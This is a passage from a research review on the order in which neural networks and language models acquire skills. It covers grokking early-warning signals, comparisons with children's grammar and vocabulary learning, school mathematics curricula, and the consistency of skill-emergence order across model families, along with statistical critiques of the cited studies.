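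*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposed a signal based on how the network groups its examples. It divides the average squared distance between groups with different answers by the average squared spread within a group, and triggers when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. On multiplication modulo 97, the signal triggered 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking in all eight seeds. The overall size of the weights, another candidate signal, dropped only after grokking in every run.

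All eight runs grokked, so they can't show how often the flag would go up in a run that never groks. The lead time also varied widely between tasks. The flag came 14,800 steps early on the five-object rearrangements but 500 steps too late in one run with more training data, which had already grokked by step 3,000, when the method takes its baseline. In another test with five seeds, accuracy 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7% to 99%. Someone who saw the flag would have reason to expect a jump but couldn't tell whether it was a few hundred steps away or many thousands. The method also needs labelled examples of the skill that were kept out of the training data, so someone has to know which skill to watch for.

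Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, did count false alarms. They recorded the probability a network assigned to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples, and fitted a simple linear model to how these probabilities changed over short stretches of training. An alarm went off when the linear model's error rose far above its baseline for that run. They tested the alarm on 17 new runs, five of which grokked. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

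| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% |
| 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% |

Since 29% of the runs grokked anyway, an alarm added fairly little information. Under the middle rule, which Wang and colleagues chose beforehand, the median lead was 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs. The underlying score ranked grokking runs above the others quite well (0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), so the main difficulty seems to be choosing a threshold that works for new runs. With only five positive cases, all these rates are very uncertain.

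Some of the false alarms may also have proved correct with longer training, since Wang and colleagues trained for at most 6,000 steps. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that holding the overall size of the weights above the level at which grokking normally occurs delays grokking but doesn't prevent it, so a run can look as if it will never grok because training stopped too soon. In the same paper, the size of the weights changed the time to grokking about 19-fold, while the learning rate changed it about twofold. If this holds up, a developer might estimate the delay better from the training settings than from an alarm, at least on tasks where someone has already measured the delay. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, instead uses a signal based on curvature, which also precedes grokking outside arithmetic.

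### Language-model pretraining

Grokking requires training a network repeatedly on a limited set of examples. Nanda and colleagues showed this with five-digit addition. A network trained on new random sums at every step improved on training and unseen sums together, while a network trained on only 700 sums grokked. Language models are trained on much of their text only once or a few times, so grokking is probably less common in them.

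The evidence so far fits this. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, but had to induce it deliberately. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic conditions had failed.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay in grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and identified the shortest phrase in each pair that contains the contrast and the context it depends on. They treated a pair as a training example if this phrase occurred in a given stretch of the training text, and as unseen otherwise. Generalisation to the unseen pairs came late for all five grammatical phenomena they studied.

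This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than that from the arithmetic experiments. Nanda and colleagues divided their sums at random, whereas phrases that occur in a text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't. A model might therefore get phrases from the text right sooner because their words are easier, without having memorised anything. A delay also doesn't show that a hidden mechanism was forming in the meantime. The odd-or-even task may be a closer comparison for most skills learned in pretraining, because models trained on fresh data improve at it suddenly.

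### Phases of one skill and an order among skills

All five of Nanda and colleagues' main runs went through memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup in that order. Memorisation finished at about the same epoch in each run, but the timing of the two later phases varied, as did the timing of the jump in test performance. Cleanup could hardly have come before circuit formation, because the network can't discard its memorised answers and still get the training sums right until it has another way to compute them.

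Not all changes inside the network fit these phases, however. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked how many independent directions the network effectively uses to represent the numbers. In some networks, this count kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after they had generalised, and measuring it at the jump overestimated its final value by a factor of three to five. In one transformer, 87% of the fall had happened by the time of the jump, but adding a standard normalisation layer, with no other change, reduced this to 25%. A single design choice can therefore determine whether an internal change mostly precedes the jump or mostly follows it.

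The three phases are stages in learning one skill, so we can't use them to predict which skill a network will learn next, for example whether it would learn addition before multiplication. Power and colleagues compared a dozen operations and found that less symmetrical ones tended to need more data. But they trained a separate network on each, so they ranked the operations by how hard they are to generalise, and we can't infer the order in which one network would learn them. The studies also don't compare these networks, which add by multiplying cosines, with people, who learn addition differently.

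The five-digit sums come closer to showing an order in which skills are learned, because the network has to produce each digit of the answer separately. With fresh data, Nanda and colleagues saw the loss on individual digits drop at different times, starting around step 150 for the first digit and around step 270 for the second. The average loss showed no separate drop for the second digit, because that drop overlapped with the end of the first digit's.

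## Language models compared with children and with school mathematics

The AlphaZero study compared a network with the history of chess and had no data on children. Psychologists have recorded what children say and which words they use at different ages, so researchers can check whether language models learn grammar and vocabulary in the same order as children. Researchers have also compared models with the order of topics in school mathematics, but educators designed that order.

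### Three stages of grammar

Evanson and colleagues trained 48 copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 model on about 180 megabytes of Wikipedia text. The copies differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran 96 tests of grammar and meaning on each model every 100 training steps. They call these tests probes, but they are behavioural tests. Each consists of pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

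By the end of training, all 48 models scored above chance on 64 of the tests. On these 64, the average rank correlation between two models' learning orders was 0.743, and none of the thousand shuffled comparisons was as high. The order was therefore fairly stable across seeds, at least for one architecture and one set of texts. Learning was also parallel across tests, with scores on 95% of them already improving within the first 300 steps.

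The data on children come from Friedmann and colleagues, who recorded 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months. They looked for 11 grammatical constructions in the children's speech and sorted the constructions into three stages. In each stage, only one construction closely matched a test that Evanson and colleagues had used.

| Stage | What the child has to say | What the model has to prefer |
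|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple sentence with the subject before the verb | The verb that agrees with its subject in a simple sentence |
| 2 | A question with a word such as "what" | The verb that agrees with its subject in a question |
| 3 | A relative clause, as in "the boy that I saw" | The verb that agrees with its subject across a relative clause |

In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy passed 55% on the three tests in the children's order. Three stages can occur in six orders, so Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶.

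That would be right if each model had picked its order independently, but the correlation of 0.743 showed that the models' orders are similar. If all the models share one order, there is only one order to compare with the children's, and it will match by chance one time in six. Training another thousand seeds would not change this. Comparing four stages instead of three would lower the probability to 1 in 24. A comparison using all 11 constructions would be stronger still, because there are 11,550 ways to divide them into stages of three, four and four, the sizes that Friedmann and colleagues found.

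The match also depends on the threshold. The correlation of 0.743, unlike the match with children, uses a threshold of 90% of final accuracy. By that rule, agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills the models learned, and one of the harder tests on questions was among the first. The researchers suspect that tests with low final accuracy cross the 90% threshold early because of noise, a problem that the plural task in the invented example at the start also had. Still, the order that repeats across seeds is different from the child-like order, and it doesn't start with the skills children learn first.

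The models' success in the third stage also came from matching the verb to the nearest noun. Even in the second stage, they barely reached chance on sentences where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. A larger GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored above 75% on such sentences, so the small models probably needed more data. If we count a stage as learned only when a model passes these harder sentences, the small models never reached the third stage and arguably not the second. The only remaining finding is that they learned simple sentences first, which would happen by chance one time in three.

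The children's scores have a different weakness. Friedmann and colleagues counted a construction as learned if it appeared in a recording of the child's speech at home, and these recordings contained 151 utterances on average. A child who uses a construction once in every 100 utterances would not produce it in about 22% of recordings of that length, rising to about 60% for a child who uses it once in every 300. Rare constructions will therefore seem to be learned later than they are.

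The models only had to prefer one sentence to another, and preferring the right verb in a question is a different task from forming the question. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), which reviews models trained on amounts of text closer to a child's, reports that models trained on 10 million words and on 50 million words fail in similar ways when they have to form questions. A fairer comparison would give children and models the same task, for example by asking children which of two sentences sounds right.

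### When children and models learn words

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) measured when four language models learned each of 611 words and compared the results with data on children. The words come from a checklist on which parents mark what their child says. Children are counted as having learned a word at the age when half of them say it. For the models, the measure was surprisal, −log₂ of the probability a model gives to the word where it occurs. A model was counted as having learned a word at the training step when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest value the model reached for that word.

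The threshold is relative, but the results hardly depend on where it is set. When Chang and Bergen moved it in steps of 10%, nearly all the effects in the table kept the same direction. GPT-2 and one LSTM, an older type of model, predict a word from only the words before it, while BERT and a second LSTM also use the words after it.

| Property of the word | Effect in models | Effect in children |
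|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier in all four | Earlier |
| Occurs in longer sentences | Later in three of four | Later |
| Has more letters | Earlier in all four | Later |
| More concrete | None | Earlier |
| Word class | Nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives in GPT-2 and one LSTM, none in the others | Nouns first, function words (such as "if") last |
| Variation explained by all five | 92% to 95% | 43% |

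Frequency alone explains 91% to 94% of the variation in the models and 1% in children. The figure for children is low partly because function words are very common and children start to say them late. Once the other properties are taken into account, children also learn frequent words earlier.

The first words that all four models learned include "the", "of" and "was", and the last include "zebra", "popsicle" and "slipper". Children start with words such as "mommy", "ball" and "woof", and "if" and "would" are among their last. "Yum" is one of the first words children say and one of the last the models learned.

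The order in which children learn words would thus be a poor guide to a model's order, but word frequency is a very good one. Anyone can count the words in ordinary text before training begins and largely predict the order in which a model will learn them. The link with frequency also fits the theory of Michaud and colleagues, though the uses of a skill are much harder to count than the uses of a word.

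Some of the differences between models and children may come from how word learning is measured in each. A child may understand a word for months before saying it, and short words are easier to pronounce. That would explain why word length has opposite effects in children and models, since models don't pronounce words. Chang and Bergen suggest that the models learned short words later because these tend to have more meanings.

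The training text, which came from books and Wikipedia, was also very different from what children hear. Its sentences averaged 15 tokens, compared with 4.5 in CHILDES, an archive of speech to children. The models trained on 852 million tokens, whereas a child hears roughly 19 million words in four years. Chang and Bergen partly allowed for these differences by counting word frequencies separately in each source, but a model trained on Wikipedia might still learn "popsicle" differently from one trained on conversations with toddlers.

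### Training on what children hear

Several recent studies have removed part of this difference by training models on speech to children. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared how fast children and models gain vocabulary from additional experience. He used repeated parent checklists for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child of age t says a particular word are

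odds = C (t/a₀)^κ / D,

where D is the difficulty of the word, a₀ is a reference age, and C covers how efficiently the child learns and how many hours the child is awake. If κ is 1, every hour of experience counts equally. A higher κ means that later experience counts for more.

Estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, a 10% increase in age multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Frank then trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, about what a child hears by the age of three, and estimated κ for each word. The values clustered around 1. The models also showed no acceleration when he trained separate ones on increasingly large parts of the data, starting at half a million words. So the difference in pace remains even when models learn from the kind of language children hear.

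In this formula, κ changes the timing of word learning but not its order. Suppose one word is ten times as difficult as another, and half of all children say the easier one at 16 months. With κ = 10.6, half of them say the harder one at about 20 months. With κ = 1, that age would be 160 months, or over 13 years. So even if children and models learned words in the same order, we couldn't use the children's ages to predict how long a model would take to get from one word to the next.

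Frank's results depend on parents' reports and on how well the formula fits them, so they don't establish what causes the acceleration. He suggests it happens because children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and because they use language they already know to work out new words. He doubts that simpler or better-ordered input causes it, because parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and sorting training text from easy to hard hasn't helped models.

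Children also differ in what they hear. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained 144 small GPT-2 models on transcripts from the homes of 16 children, with 100,000 words per model. The transcripts come from BabyView, a collection of videos filmed from the child's point of view. Each model predicted new speech from the home it was trained on better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average. Nearly 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of tested words that were absent from the model's training data, which can include names, household expressions and words for rare objects. Scores on grammar differed little between homes.

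We therefore expect the order of word learning to vary more between homes than the order of grammar learning, but Feng and Frank compared trained models, not the training steps at which each skill appeared.

Grammar and meaning also improve at different rates with more of this data. *Baby Scale* (2026), an earlier study of BabyView, found that models trained on the transcripts improved acceptably on grammar as the amount of text grew, but improved less on word meanings and world knowledge than models trained on artificial dialogues. People score 96.4% on BLiMP, one of the collections of sentence pairs that Evanson and colleagues used. The best model trained on 10 million words scores 81%, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, and much of the progress in grammar happens before models reach that amount of text.

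### False beliefs and core knowledge

Psychologists also use the false-belief test to study when children begin to reason about other people's beliefs. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else then moves it. The child has to say where the character will look. In the true-belief version, the character sees the move, so the right answer is the object's new location.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested both versions on models from two families with public checkpoints, Pythia and OLMo 2. Every model did better on true beliefs, where the character knows what the reader knows. The Pythia model with 12 billion weights came close to the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion on true beliefs but not on false ones. We would expect this if models learn to track the object before they learn to track what the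 character knows.

But part of this order follows from the design of the test. A model that always names the object's real location gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong, so any model that can follow the object will pass the true-belief version at least as early as the false-belief one. Similarly, part of the order in which legal moves appeared in the chess transformer followed from the definitions.

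A model may also pass the false-belief version without a child's understanding of other minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the parts of a trained model that respond to false beliefs, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared with outdated photographs, which involve nobody's beliefs, and in tasks that don't use natural language. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism specific to beliefs. If it relies mostly on detecting mismatches in general, the checkpoint at which it passes the test and the age at which a child does show when two different abilities develop.

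Children know some things before they learn language. *BabyVision* (2026), a set of visual tests for comparing models with children of different ages, cites evidence that infants understand by three or four months that a hidden object still exists. Psychologists call this early understanding of objects, space, numbers and agents core knowledge. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) argues that core knowledge appears too early to come from language, and that the real problem with models is that they fail to acquire simple abilities at all. If so, a model trained on text could learn to write grammatical sentences about a hidden ball before it learned that the ball still exists. Testing this would require running core-knowledge tests at many checkpoints during training, because a finished model's failures don't show the order in which it learned the abilities it has.

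### School mathematics

*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum used in 41 US states. The curriculum is divided into standards, each of which describes one skill that pupils should learn in a given grade. Mishra and colleagues chose 44 standards from kindergarten to eighth grade, roughly ages 5 to 14, and wrote rules for each that generate problems in symbols. GPT-4 put these problems into ordinary language, then translated each one back into symbols without seeing the original. The team discarded any problem whose answer had changed, which left 4,900 problems.

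They tested Pythia 12B on these problems at several checkpoints. After 28,000 training steps, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By 57,000 steps, its accuracy on this skill had reached 37%. Its best results by then also included two first-grade standards, both covering word problems with numbers up to 20. Around halfway through training, it began to do well at evaluating powers such as squares and cubes, which pupils learn in sixth grade.

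The model learned the kindergarten, first-grade and sixth-grade skills in the school order, but skipped most of the standards between first and sixth grade. Only seven of the 44 standards had reached 30% accuracy by the end of training. The four skills above are among these seven, so at most three of the more than a dozen standards tested for grades two to five can have reached that level. The model therefore learned powers before nearly all of them. A likely reason is that a model can memorise the squares and cubes of small numbers, while a third-grade word problem may take several steps.

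The Pythia result also comes from a single training run, so we can't rule out that it reflects the order of the training data. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) warns that data order may produce an apparent developmental sequence. Data order can hardly explain the sequence shared by Evanson and colleagues' models, because they shuffled the data differently for each seed.

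In a revised version of the study, Mishra and colleagues used checkpoints of OLMo, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports that many skills appeared in an order that correlates with the order schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though models see most of their data in a jumbled order. Ai2 gives no figure for the correlation.

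Even a high correlation between grade and the order in which models learn would be unsurprising, because later grades have harder problems. In the 2024 study, the models' average accuracy was between 87% and 91% for kindergarten to third grade. From fourth to eighth grade, it was 70%, 59%, 78%, 57% and 38%. The rank correlation between grade and average accuracy works out at −0.88. These scores come from finished models, so they don't show the order in which the models learned. But if models generally learn easier problems first, that order will also correlate with grade.

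Grade level is a much weaker guide to individual skills. On a fourth-grade standard about arithmetic with large numbers, Google's Gemma 7B scored 94% and Microsoft's phi-2 scored 22%. On comparing two fractions, also a fourth-grade standard, Gemma 7B scored 19% and phi-2 scored 90%, though the two models had almost the same overall accuracy. If a skill counts as learned at an absolute threshold of 50% accuracy, each model learned one of these skills but not the other, so no single curriculum could give the right order for both.

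A match with the curriculum is also weak evidence of a match with child development. *Mathfish* (2024), which tests whether models can tell which standard a problem belongs to, notes that the Common Core was meant to follow how students' learning progresses, and describes a map that experts drew of the connections between its standards. Teachers then teach in that order, and few children learn to solve equations before someone shows them how. When a model learns in the same order, it has gone from simpler problems to harder ones, as the curriculum's designers did. Comparing models with children's development would require knowing the order in which children pick up mathematical skills without being taught them in sequence.

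Some of the school order follows from mathematics itself. *Peano* (2022) describes an agent that practises problems in random order and builds reusable solution methods, some of which use others. A method must come after any method it uses, which also puts the problems in a partial order. For example, exercises in combining like terms (turning 2x + 3x into 5x) come before equations that require it. The paper compares this order with that of Khan Academy, an online school. The two orders can agree because some problems need the solutions to others, even if the agent is unlike a child.

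### Explaining agreement and disagreement

Evanson and colleagues suggest that their models may have learned grammar in a consistent order because simple sentences are more common than nested ones, or because they are less complex. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, but researchers could test them by removing simple sentences from the training text until relative clauses were more common. If models still learned agreement in simple sentences first, complexity would be the better explanation.

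Word frequency explains most of the order in which models learn words, but it can't explain why children say "ball" before "if". Where models and children learn grammar in the same order, frequency may be part of the reason, since the simplest constructions are probably also the most common in both children's speech and Wikipedia. This resembles broad-to-fine learning, where a network and a child follow the same order only if their experience has the same structure.

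A third possibility is that some skills depend on others. A relative clause contains a small sentence of its own, so a learner might have to master simple sentences first. The models' later skills were already improving before the earlier ones were complete, which is evidence against a strict version of this. Partial progress on simple sentences could still be enough to start on harder ones. Some of the early improvement may also have come from the nearest-noun shortcut, which doesn't require understanding clauses.

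*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests more broadly that language has a hierarchical structure that leads any learner, biological or artificial, along a similar path. It describes work in which models' representations first resembled language features found in children's brains and later resembled those found only in adults' brains. A shared path would account for rough similarities, such as learning sounds or letters before words and words before sentences. It fits vocabulary less well, because models learn words like "the" early, while children learning the same language start with words like "mommy".

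The most obvious explanation for that difference is that children see, touch and want things, while these models had only text. Children learn concrete words earlier even when frequency is held constant, but concreteness had no effect on when the models learned a word. Chang and Bergen cite earlier work in which a network learned one-word utterances in a child-like order when its inputs described conceptual categories and relations. That result supports the explanation, although the network's inputs already contained much of what a child must work out.

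BabyView allows a more direct test because it contains both video and transcripts. Researchers could train one model on the transcripts alone and another on the same transcripts with the video. If sensory experience causes children to learn concrete words earlier, the model trained with video should learn "ball" earlier relative to "if" than the text-only model does.

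## The order of skills across language models

If all language models learned skills in the same order, a developer could measure that order once, on a small public model, and know roughly what to expect from a new one. Researchers first tested this idea on grammar. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues compared models of different sizes, designs and training texts on the 67 grammatical contrasts in BLiMP. At each checkpoint, they measured each model's accuracy on every contrast, then calculated how closely two models' accuracies correlated across the contrasts.

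Four copies of a small GPT-2 that differed only in their seed had very similar lists from about 10,000 training steps onward. A larger GPT-2 learned faster, so Choshen and colleagues compared it with the small one at points where both predicted text equally well, and the correlation was above 0.9. Changing the training text lowered the correlation more than changing the seed did, though this effect weakened as training went on. Two models were usually most alike when their average accuracy was about the same. This suggests that a model's average score is largely enough to tell which contrasts it has learned.

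At the same average accuracy, a model that only counts five-word sequences succeeded on different contrasts from the neural networks. The order the neural networks share is therefore not just a ranking from easy to hard that any method of predicting words would follow.

But these correlations compare accuracy at one moment, not when skills emerged. Two models' accuracies can correlate at 0.9 even if the models pass a threshold in different orders on contrasts with similar accuracies. Evanson and colleagues measured when each skill emerged and found an average correlation of just 0.743 between models that differed only in their seed.

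Around the same time, other researchers probed the language model RoBERTa at successive checkpoints. Their work and similar studies suggested that models learn word forms, syntax and basic word meanings early, mostly in the first 5% to 15% of their first pass through the data. These studies did not settle the order in which models learn later skills.

### The implicit curriculum

Liu, Sun and colleagues tested a much wider range of skills. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that, whatever the model and data mixture, language models learn skills in a predictable order, with composite skills after their components. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together.

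| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Capitalise | b | B |
| Add "-ing" | run | running |
| Translate into French | hello | bonjour |
| Name the capital | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Add "-ing", then capitalise | run | RUNNING |
| Form the plural, then reverse | child | nerdlihc |
| Translate into French, capitalise, then reverse | hello | RUOJNOB |

Other simple tasks cover arithmetic, logic, vocabulary and reading comprehension. The researchers ran the tasks on about 20 checkpoints of each model. The models come from four families (Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360) and have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers report nine models in the text of the paper, but their main comparison includes ten, which makes 45 pairs.

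With an absolute threshold of 80% accuracy, copying and simple coreference (working out whom "she" refers to) came first. Changing between capital and small letters came next, then word forms such as plurals, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. The harder tasks and many of the composites came last or not at all.

The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. If the ranks behave roughly like normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.81 means that two randomly chosen tasks emerge in the same order in both models about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated orders. Most of the errors would involve tasks that emerge close together, and a forecaster most needs to separate those tasks to predict what comes next.

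The order of skills was hardly more similar within model families (average published correlation 0.82) than between them (0.81). Size seems to matter more. The six models with at least 7 billion parameters have an average correlation of 0.88 with one another, but only 0.77 with the four smaller models. For example, OLMo 2 1B correlates more strongly with Pythia 1.4B (0.92), which comes from another developer, than with OLMo 2 7B (0.80). To predict the order in a large model, a developer would therefore do better to measure it on another large model than on a small one from the same family.

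These results are encouraging for skills that draw on ordinary text, but most of the tasks involve short manipulations of common words and numbers. None tests programming, and only two test facts about countries. The theories of small networks predict that the order will vary most between skills that depend on different sources of text, and these tasks provide little evidence about this prediction.

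### The effect of the threshold

Liu, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with other rules for deciding when a task is learned. The last four rows of the table leave out Pythia 2.8B and so cover 36 pairs.

| A task emerges when the model reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
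| 50% of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The models' skill orders agree much less under the relative thresholds. By the last rule, the skill orders of Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B correlate at 0.08, which is indistinguishable from no relation, compared with 0.66 under the ordinary 80% threshold.

Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach a relative threshold early while still unable to do the task. They argue that a model reaches an absolute threshold when its method for the task starts to work, and that different models reach this point in the same order across tasks.

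This is plausible, but absolute thresholds leave many unlearned tasks tied for last place, which can raise the correlation, as it did in the invented example. Under a relative threshold, almost every task counts as learned at some point, because the threshold depends on the model's own best score, however poor. Some of the drop from 0.81 to 0.50 could therefore come from having fewer ties.

The possible size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that two models fail to learn the same fraction f of a large set of tasks, and learn the rest in completely unrelated orders. The correlation is then

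ρ = 3f / (3f + (1 − f)²).

The second column of the table below gives this value. The third shows how strongly the orders of the learned tasks would have to correlate for the overall figure to be 0.81.

| Tasks that neither model learns | Overall correlation if the learned tasks come in unrelated orders | Correlation among learned tasks that gives 0.81 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.74 |
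| 20% | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.18 |

If two models failed to learn the same 30% of tasks, an overall correlation of 0.81 would mean a correlation of only 0.46 among the tasks they did learn, which is about the correlation found with relative thresholds.

For small models the share of unlearned tasks can be large. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used tasks from the same collection to follow models with 254 million parameters through about 100 billion tokens of text. They kept the tasks on which at least one of their specially prepared models reached 80%, which left only 17. The larger models in the main study must have learned many more, and two models of different sizes will rarely fail on exactly the same tasks, so the table shows the effect at its strongest.

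Shared failures are a kind of agreement between models, and they help with prediction. If several models of a certain size couldn't reverse a translated word, the next model of that size probably won't either. But shared failures show which tasks are hard, not the order in which a model learns the tasks it can learn. Calculating correlations only on the tasks that both models in a pair had learned would separate learning order from difficulty.

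### Ties at the start, and small tests

Tasks also tie because the checkpoints are far apart. The study follows the OLMo and LLM360 models over a trillion tokens and the Pythia models over 300 billion. With about 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, that is one every 50 billion tokens for OLMo and LLM360 and one every 15 billion for Pythia. The correlations use 93 to 107 tasks per pair (more than the 91 the paper lists), so even if tasks emerged at a steady rate, about five would emerge at each checkpoint.

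Skills probably don't emerge at a steady rate. Cheng and colleagues found that all their models reached about 80% on BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens and hardly improved after that. If a model were saved only every 50 billion tokens, all the skills it learned that early would already be present at the first checkpoint and would tie for first place. If the same skills tied in another model, the correlation between the two models' orders would rise, just as it does with ties for last place. Ties in the middle of the order could raise or lower it.

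As in the chess and Hex studies, widely spaced measurements can hide a finer order. Here, two tasks dated to the same point in training could have emerged up to 50 billion tokens apart.

Some tests are also very short. Basic arithmetic and string analogies have ten questions each. A model that would get 70% right on a long test has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten, so it could pass the 80% threshold early by luck. The rule that requires three successful checkpoints in a row makes this less likely, and on the same 36 pairs it lowers the mean correlation only from 0.82 to 0.79, so lucky passes don't explain much of the agreement. But repeating the same ten questions would not reveal that a test happened to be easy, because every model would find it easy.

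### Composite tasks and their components

Components would be natural precursors to monitor if composite skills always emerged after them. Liu, Sun and colleagues compared when composites and their components emerged in 76 cases. The composite emerged no earlier than either component in 54 cases (71%), before one component in 19, and before both in three.

Composites tend to come later than their components. If a composite and its two components came in random order without ties, the composite would be last in a third of cases, or about 25 of the 76. The observed number was 54, more than twice that. Strong inversions, in which the composite came first, were much rarer than the 25 or so expected by chance.

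One in three is a somewhat low baseline for comparison, because the count includes ties. If the three tasks were equally likely to emerge at any of 20 checkpoints, the composite would emerge no earlier than either component 36% of the time. If nearly everything emerged within three checkpoints, the figure would be 52%.

Composites that the model never learned count the same way. Suppose a model learns all the components, never learns 40% of the composites, and learns the rest at random times. The expected share is then 60%, even though the composites it does learn don't tend to follow their components.

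The 76 cases are also not independent. Most of the composites reuse the same few operations, such as reversing or capitalising a word, so anything unusual about one operation affects many cases at once.

A model could also learn a composite task late for reasons other than needing the component skills first. "RUOJNOB" is not a word found in ordinary text, and the model probably has to write it in several pieces, which makes an exact match harder. The task could therefore come late even if the model did it without using its ability to translate or capitalise.

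All three strong inversions involve the task of giving a first letter. The published example of this component uses a whole sentence as input, while the composites that use it take a single word, so the component test may be harder than the step the composite requires. A model can also sometimes guess the first letter of a French translation from the English word without translating it, because the two languages share a lot of vocabulary.

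For monitoring a training run, the 22 exceptions matter more than the average, because someone who tested for a composite skill only after both components had appeared would have been late in those cases, which are 29% of the 76. The other 54 cases don't guarantee a warning either, because they include any in which the composite and a component emerged at the same checkpoint, where the lead time is zero.

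### Predicting a held-out task

Liu, Sun and colleagues also tried to predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change over training without using its scores on that task. They used function vectors, which are patterns in a model's activations that represent a task. For instance, when a prompt contains several examples such as "b, B" and "f, F", the activations include a pattern that represents capitalising. Earlier researchers found that adding this pattern to the activations for a prompt without examples can make the model carry out the task.

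For each task, Liu, Sun and colleagues built a vector from such activations. In eight of the nine models in this test, they used everything that passes from one particular layer to the next, but in OLMo 2 13B they used only selected attention heads. They expected tasks with similar vectors to improve at similar times.

To turn similarity into a prediction, they used kernel ridge regression. In its usual form, the similarity between two tasks with vectors v and vᵢ is

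k(v, vᵢ) = exp(−‖v − vᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The predicted accuracy on the held-out task at training step t is then

ŷ(t) = kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y(t).

Here y(t) lists the accuracies on the other tasks at step t, k lists those tasks' similarities to the held-out task, K contains their similarities to one another, and I is the identity matrix. The number σ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and λ keeps the result from depending too heavily on any one task.

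The predicted score is a weighted sum of the other tasks' scores. Suppose the held-out task is to translate from French and capitalise, and the weights are 0.6 for translating from Spanish and capitalising and 0.4 for only translating from French. If the model scores 50% and 70% on those tasks at some checkpoint, its predicted score on the held-out task at that checkpoint is 58%.

The predictions were fairly accurate on 26 composite tasks. R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across the nine models, and the average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. For OLMo 2 7B, the predicted curve for translating from French and capitalising was almost exact, with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 points. Translating into French and capitalising was harder to predict, with an R² of 0.51.

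The predictions depended on comparisons with other composite tasks. When Liu, Sun and colleagues used only simple tasks, the average error rose in every model, by a mean of 13.5 points.

| Model | R², all tasks | Average error | R², simple tasks only | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.68 | 19.5 points | 0.72 | 30.1 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.77 | 6.8 points | 0.69 | 20.8 points |
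| Pythia 12B | 0.81 | 13.6 points | 0.79 | 19.4 points |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.84 | 9.9 points | 0.86 | 24.2 points |

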